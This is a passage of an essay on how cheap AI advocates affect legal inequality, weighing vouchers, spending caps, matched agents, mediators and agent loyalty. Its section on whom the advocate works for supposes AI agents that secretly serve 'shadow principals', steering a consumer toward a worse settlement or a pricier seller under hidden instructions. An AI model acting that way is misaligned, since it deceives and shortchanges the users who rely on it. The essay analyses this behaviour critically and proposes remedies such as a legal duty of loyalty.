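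Frederick Wilmot-Smith goes further in *Equal Justice* (2019). Gilles and Friedman report in *Examining the Case for Socialized Law* that he would cap lawyers' fees, forbid people to hire lawyers outside the public system, and abolish private arbitration. One of his reasons, De Girolamo writes in *Frederick Wilmot-Smith, Equal Justice* (2021), is that powerful people who have to use the public system will push to improve it.

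One objection to equalizing resources is that people should be free to spend their own money on defending themselves. Wilmot-Smith replies that a state doesn't interfere with anyone's freedom by refusing to enforce a contract, since the coercion comes from enforcing it. This reply works less well for AI, because a company that runs a model on its own computers has no contract with a lawyer that the state could refuse to enforce. To equalize resources, the state would have to limit what the company computes, which is clearly interference.

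Another objection is that equalizing resources could make courts less accurate. *Leveling Down Legal Resources* (2024) challenges the assumption that money mainly helps the rich win cases they should lose. Suppose courts decide 80 of 100 disputes correctly when both sides have equal resources, and their mistakes hurt rich and poor equally often. Now suppose the rich outspend the poor and win ten more cases. Courts then get 90 right if the rich would otherwise have lost those ten by mistake, but only 70 if they deserved to lose them.

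Katz's version of the contest model suggests that the firm's cost advantage does more harm than good, because it protects the firm from a few weak claims but defeats many more strong ones. Suppose half of claimants have strong cases, half have weak ones, and legal work costs every claimant four times as much as it costs the firm. The side with the better case then wins about 83% of the time, compared with 90% when costs are equal. This is only a model, and how the two effects balance in practice is an empirical question.

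Gilles and Friedman would rather raise the minimum level of representation than cap the maximum. They point out that poor people's opponents are often government agencies, debt collectors or property managers, which mostly use ordinary lawyers. These opponents win largely because the poor have no lawyer at all, so restricting elite law firms would change little. The eviction trials support this view. But if AI gives everyone a competent advocate, differences between advocates will account for more of the inequality, and the case for a cap will get stronger.

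### Vouchers and public advocates

Krier suggests "agent vouchers", modeled on Sweden's school vouchers. The government would give people generous credits for important matters such as health care, but none for arguments about garage parking. Alternatively, it could give everyone the same amount of computing power to use as they like, so officials wouldn't have to decide which disputes matter.

Ranking disputes is hard. According to Gilles and Friedman, Wilmot-Smith doubted that any principle could rank them neatly, partly because a small injustice to many people may outweigh a serious one to a single person. Human legal aid providers have to rank disputes anyway, because there is never enough legal aid. The New Republic's *Socialized Law* cites a 2009 study that found one legal aid lawyer for every 6,415 poor people in the United States, compared with one private lawyer for every 429 other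 people.

AI could make such rationing mostly unnecessary. A leading model can prepare a fairly large case for about $20 at current prices. Each year, 15 million state civil cases involve someone without a lawyer, and spending $20 on one such person in each case would cost $300 million. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid nationwide, had a budget of $410 million in 2017. The bill would rise if free advocates led more people to sue, but it would still be small for a national program.

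Vouchers clearly raise the minimum level of representation, but their effect on the gap between the two sides depends on how the richer side responds, as the simple contest formula shows. In the table, the case is worth 100 to whoever wins it, each unit of effort costs 1, and the poorer side can afford only one unit.

| Rule | Poorer side's effort | Richer side's effort | Poorer side's chance of winning |
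|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Cap of 5 units for each side | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Voucher for 9 units | 10 | 22 | 32% |
| Same voucher and a cap of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Richer side must pay for its opponent to match it | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The voucher triples the poorer side's chance of winning, but the richer side more than doubles its effort in response. The poorer side gets an even chance only when the voucher is combined with a cap. Agmon proposes something close to this combination.

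Letting people add their own money to a voucher would also preserve some inequality. Sweden bars schools that accept vouchers from charging parents extra. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to enforce, because someone could use the voucher with one provider and secretly pay another.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving everyone's agent an equal amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing and private datasets. The result would count as fair if nobody preferred what another person's agent had bought to what their own had bought, a test taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The paper acknowledges that better agents might bid more cleverly, and that people without an agent would need some other protection.

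The government could also provide the advocate itself, as it provides public defenders. Philadelphia's Defender Association shows that such an office can do well when properly funded, but underfunding has left New York with too few tenant lawyers. An AI office would need fewer staff but would have to keep replacing its models. It would also need to be independent, since a person contesting a benefit cut shouldn't have to rely on software controlled by the agency that made the cut. Vouchers would reduce both problems by letting people choose their provider.

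Krier also mentions a "right to an agent" without defining it in detail. It could mean that the government must pay for a person's agent, or that a company must deal with the one a person already has. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* defends a version of the second, under which a person's agent should normally be able to use any online service the person may use, unless the platform can point to a concrete harm.

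American law gives platforms much more control than that. Their terms of service can ban automated access, and they can sue companies whose agents get around technical barriers. The paper describes a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity that reflects an emerging standard requiring permission from both the user and the platform. An agent paid for with a voucher would be little use against an insurer whose website could lock it out.

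### Limits on spending and length

Courts already use page limits to cap what each side can submit, and AI makes these limits more important. The man whom a California court ordered to pay more than $66,000 in legal fees has appealed, and Strom reports that his opening brief is 456 pages long. Most of those pages are motions he had already filed.

Page limits narrow one kind of gap, because the richer side can't win by filing more pages than its opponent can answer. But the richer side can still put more work into each page. A company could have AI write 500 versions of a 20-page brief, test them on a simulated judge and file the best one. A tenant might be able to afford only two versions.

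A cap on total spending would cover that extra work, but courts would have trouble enforcing it because a large insurer uses the same staff, models and settlement records in thousands of disputes. Someone would have to decide how much of those shared costs belongs to one claim, and the insurer would have good reason to report a low figure.

A cap can also be too low. Philadelphia paid appointed lawyers flat fees, which worked much like a cap on one side's preparation, and their clients got much longer sentences than public defenders' clients did. Agmon considers whether the rich might respond to limits by moving their disputes to private arbitration. Wilmot-Smith's answer is to abolish arbitration, but that would also affect people who have good reasons to prefer it. There is little precedent for going as far as he proposes. Gilles and Friedman mention Libya, which in the 1980s made lawyers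 either join a state office, where the state set their fees, or stop practicing.

### Making the loser or the richer side pay

Making the loser pay both sides' costs can push both sides to spend even more, and it frightens people who can't afford to lose. A one-way rule avoids the second problem. Many American civil rights laws let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees from the defendant, while a losing plaintiff usually doesn't have to pay the defendant's.

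Cheap AI makes such a rule less valuable. In the $10,000 consumer claim, a one-way rule raises the settlement by $1,800 when going to court costs the consumer $3,000, but by only $180 with a $300 AI advocate. The rule would still help when a case needs an expensive expert, whom AI can't replace.

Another option is to make the richer side pay for its opponent to match its spending. In the table, this removes any reason to outspend a poor opponent, because each extra unit of effort would cost twice as much and bring no advantage. The rule equalizes spending but doesn't set a minimum, so both sides may do too little work for the judge to learn the truth. It would therefore work better alongside a voucher.

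California's family courts can already order a wealthier spouse to contribute to the other's legal fees, so that both have access to a lawyer. Divorcing spouses have to disclose their finances, but a court would have difficulty measuring a company's spending, as it would under a cap. The company might also recover some of the cost of contributing from its customers, as New York's landlords did through higher rents.

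### Agents of similar ability

A different approach is to equalize the agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) suggests that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, which might slow an arms race. Each agent would carry a credential describing its model, tools and abilities. Independent clearinghouses, similar to the systems that handle online payments, would check transactions for fraud and manipulation.

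Requiring both sides to use equally capable agents would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't guarantee either side a good agent, since both could be weak. It could work for simple sales, because the better model's price advantage in Anthropic's office market nearly disappeared when both sides had it.

"The same capability" is harder to define. Leading models from different companies divided the surplus very unevenly in Liang and Xu's negotiations, although a general ranking would have put them close together. An agent's results also depend on its instructions, the amount of computing it uses and its private data. Two agents with the same model could pass the check even if only one could consult a million past settlements.

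People also need alternatives before they can refuse a mismatch. Someone selling a used bike can wait for another buyer, but a tenant whose lease ends next month can't easily refuse to deal with the landlord's agent. Matching would therefore have to be compulsory where people most need it.

A court or platform could impose rules to make AI representation more equal. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a third party should influence which agents people deploy before those agents meet. The third party could ban certain tools, tax them or recommend a combination that suits everyone.

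One of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples shows that such rules don't necessarily promote equality. Two parties negotiate a contract, and only the second can use a tool that looks up market prices. Without a rule, both choose a cheap model, the second party uses the tool, and each ends up with a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the split becomes unequal, with 4.62 for the first party and 3.85 for the second. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could aim for fairness instead, but it would have to choose that goal.

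### A neutral mediator

The two sides could also share one AI that helps them settle. In the $10,000 claim, before either side had AI, a mediator proposing the midpoint between the two fallbacks would have suggested $5,500 instead of $4,500, which would have helped someone who is bad at haggling.

The midpoint still depends on each side's fallback. If both sides have cheap advocates but the consumer urgently needs cash, the midpoint is $4,750. A mediator that proposed the expected judgment of $6,000 would keep the consumer from losing money by being in a hurry, and the firm should still accept, because a trial would cost it $6,200 on average. This is one of the few remedies that could offset a difference in patience, but it works only if the firm trusts the mediator's estimate and can't hold out for less, as it might if it knew the consumer was desperate.

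The mediator also has to be neutral in practice. If the firm chooses and pays for the mediator, its maker has a reason to please the firm, which will bring hundreds more disputes. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a self-interested go-between has power over two parties who can deal only through it. A consumer could also tell such a mediator things that an advocate would keep secret, such as when the rent is due.

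The best precedent is mediation by human housing specialists, which may be one reason why tenants in the Massachusetts Housing Court did about as well with limited help as with full representation. Researchers in Los Angeles plan to test an AI tool for settling eviction cases online, and the results could show whether software can have the same effect.

### Judges who investigate and simpler procedures

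A good advocate matters less if judges question witnesses and direct the investigation themselves, as they do in many European countries, instead of relying on each side's lawyers. This can help people without an advocate, because they still get a proper inquiry. It can also narrow the gap between the two sides, because a rich opponent has less to gain from a brilliant advocate.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that this is too much for one person. As Agmon explains, Fuller thought a judge would have to sympathize with each side enough to build its best case, then distrust that same work when deciding.

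AI could weaken this objection. A court could have separate AI systems prepare the best case for each side, so the judge wouldn't have to argue both sides herself. But if both systems ran on the same model, they might miss the same arguments. A court's system would also have to ask people for facts they don't realize are important, and many would be reluctant to confide in it, especially when the government is their opponent.

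Simpler rules would reduce the need for investigation. Agmon limits his argument to cases that require legal argument, because money is unlikely to matter when the evidence is sufficient and the law is clear. Suppose a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days or pay the tenant double. A tenant needs only the dates to win, and more computing power would not help the landlord. Small claims courts simplify procedure in a similar way by dropping many formal rules.

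Simple rules can be unfair because they don't account for circumstances. The landlord might have been in the hospital on day 30, or the tenant might have given the wrong address. Each exception makes the rule fairer in some cases but also gives the side with the better advocate more to argue about.

### Who the advocate works for

These measures will help little if the advocate secretly works for someone else. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as the company that developed it, the platform it runs on or an advertiser. As agents do more of people's browsing, businesses may spend less on advertising to people and more on influencing the agents.

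Suppose a free advocate handles the $10,000 claim, and its maker earns a fee from firms whose disputes settle quickly. A loyal advocate would get the consumer $5,850, but this one recommends accepting $5,000. The result still looks like a success because the consumer would have received $4,500 without AI.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem in shopping. An agent helps the user by buying an item for less than their maximum price, but disloyally picks a more expensive seller because that seller has a deal with the agent's maker. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this could easily happen because companies routinely add their own instructions to the user's request, and could keep those instructions secret.

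Krier expects competition to solve most of the problem, because in a market where switching is nearly free, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to become harder, because an agent that has spent years learning about its user will serve them better than a new one. Krier's argument also depends on people noticing when an agent is disloyal, and a slightly biased agent would be even harder to detect than the weaker model in Anthropic's office market.

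Kapoor and colleagues want governments to promote "agent advocates", which act only for their users, over "platform agents", which a platform company controls. An agent advocate might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They propose three measures:

- Governments should give the public access to computing and to capable models that platforms don't own.
- Open technical standards should let agents from different providers work together safely.
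- Competition regulators should stop platforms from shutting out users' agents.

These measures would let people switch if their provider became disloyal. But Kapoor and colleagues admit that the technical problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out serving users could later stop. Independent agents may also be less capable, since the best open models are some months behind the best public ones. That gap matters little for a letter about a deposit but could matter in a complicated lawsuit.

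A legal duty of loyalty would target the provider's incentives. Human agents already have such a duty, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that it requires them to put the principal's interests ahead of their own in everything they do in that role. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that no such duty currently covers conversational AI.

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers should owe this duty to people who come to rely on an assistant over time. A developer could violate it without harming anyone. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee also profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client can't rely on a judgment made under a conflict of interest.

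On this view, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, or stop the activity if that is impossible. An AI company could eliminate the conflict in the consumer's case by refusing fees from firms that its users have disputes with. Its interest in keeping users engaged would be harder to eliminate. For that conflict, Lange recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behavior, keeping records of decisions, and having outsiders review the training.

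Lange also thinks developers should give notice before making important changes. Someone in the middle of a lawsuit would need to know that their plan was about to switch them to a weaker model.

Lange leaves for later work the question of how to treat users with opposing interests, such as the two sides of a dispute. A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, but a tenant and a landlord may well use the same company's model, and the landlord may pay that company a thousand times as much. Banning companies from serving both sides would be impractical when only a few make the best models. A workable rule might require the company to keep the two sides' information separate, give neither side's agent hidden instructions that favor the other, and let auditors check that it has done both.

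### Rules on AI legal help in 2025 and 2026

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, and how this applies to chatbots is unresolved. In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license. Strom reports the insurer's claim that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability dispute she had already settled. If such claims succeed, AI companies may stop giving specific legal advice to the public.

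New York legislators were considering a bill that month that would have the same effect more directly. It would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and allow lawsuits against chatbot owners who broke the ban. The bill would protect some people from bad advice but also take away the only help that many tenants and debtors can afford. Unless it also stopped lawyers from using AI in their own work, landlords and debt collectors would keep most of the benefit of AI, and their advantage over tenants and debtors would grow.

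Some courts have been more welcoming. The Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, which took effect in January 2025, allows people without lawyers to use AI if they follow the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else.

Courts mostly deal with bad AI advice by punishing the person who relied on it. Between mid-2023 and March 2026, courts in the United States fined at least 24 self-represented litigants over their use of AI, according to a database that Strom cites. More than half of those fines came after the start of December 2025. The database recorded 52 rulings that found improper use of AI in February 2026, up from two in February 2025.

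The database's creator told Strom that many of these litigants also behaved badly in other ways, so the fines may often be fair. But a tenant who trusts an invented citation in good faith bears all the consequences of the mistake, while a tenant with a human lawyer can usually expect the lawyer to be held responsible. Making AI providers liable for such errors would protect users better than a ban and give providers a reason to check citations before anyone files them. It could also lead them to charge for legal help that is now free.
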